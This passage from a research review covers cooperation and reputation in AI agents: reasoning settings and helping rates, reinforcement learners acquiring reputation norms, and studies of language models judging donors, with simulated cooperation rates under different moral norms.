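Most of these comparisons are also between models that differ in much more than reasoning, but two cases come closer to isolating its effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Reasoner are the same model with thinking mode off and on. They behaved alike in most conditions, and the clearest difference was at δ = 0.1, where thinking reduced help from 27% to zero. In the public goods game, o3-mini agents contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high setting had only one run. Neither case suggests that more reasoning generally makes a model less cooperative.

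Small models with limited reasoning ability can be generous even when it does not benefit them. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models with changing partners. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Language models may cooperate partly because they were trained on a lot of human writing about gossip, manners and punishment, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learners start without this knowledge and learn by trying actions and gradually choosing those that earned more.

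The learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) meet at random, and both partners decide simultaneously whether to help. Each sees the other's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. Under image scoring, they can learn to cooperate if δq exceeds c/b, which is essentially the equilibrium condition for reputation among strangers. Under the leading eight norms, with all reputations visible, δ must exceed c/b for them to learn to cooperate.

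The designer supplies the norm in that model, and the agents learn only how to act. A 2024 system by Smit and Santos works the same way, according to *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026). The agents in the 2026 paper also learn how to assign reputations. An earlier approach by Anastassacos and colleagues adds some agents that already follow a fixed norm and gives learners an extra, imagined reward calculated from the game's payoffs.

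*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) separates a learner's decision about how to treat a partner with a given reputation from its decision about what to tell others about a donor. The second decision is harder to learn from payoffs if a report never affects the player who makes it. Such a player is indifferent between reports, and honest gossip in the repaired theorem depends on the same indifference.

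### Language models as judges of reputation

People may also ask a language model how to judge someone who refused to help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models short stories in which a donor helps a recipient or refuses. Each prompt stated the recipient's reputation and asked whether the donor was good or bad. The 43,200 prompts varied the names, the setting and the kind of help.

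Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one, but they differed over bad recipients. Most approved of helping bad recipients but judged refusals to help them inconsistently, which puts these models between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions were usually closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, under which helping a bad recipient is wrong.

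Verdicts on the same act could also change with the people's gender or apparent cultural background, and especially with the setting. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts were fairly consistent across stories, while Grok 2's varied much more.

To estimate the effect on human cooperation, Pires and colleagues simulated populations of 100 people who all judged each other by a single norm. The simulated people could always help, never help or help only those with a good reputation, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. With b = 5c, a 1% error rate and reputations that everyone shared, average cooperation was:

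| Norm | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the models' norms fell between image scoring and simple standing, so they would sustain cooperation rates of roughly 50 to 75%. GPT-4o did worse than its position near simple standing would suggest, because it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a good recipient, and even occasional approval of this kind rewards selfish players.

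Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation when reputations were shared, but almost none when people formed separate opinions and could disagree. In the second case, Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level. An image scorer looks only at what the donor did, so two observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor. A shared reputation system and a collection of privately run assistants may therefore need different norms.

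These simulations assume that people adopt the model's verdicts completely. Pires and colleagues did not test whether real users would do so, or whether they would then treat others differently.

Instructions can change how a model judges. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their verdicts could influence people and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. In a public reputation system, where everyone shares the same opinions, that norm sustains less cooperation than simple standing, so the instruction could backfire. Asking the models to imagine themselves as the donor made Phi-4 more lenient but moved Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning.

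Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge behavior in a three-player public goods game. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of almost every contribution and disapproved of almost every refusal. After an explanation of the principles behind successful norms, they accepted refusals more often when both partners had bad reputations. But when exactly one partner had a bad reputation, they only occasionally excused a good player for refusing, even though the norms that best sustain cooperation in this game all do. A group that relied on these judgments would punish members for withholding help from a free-rider.
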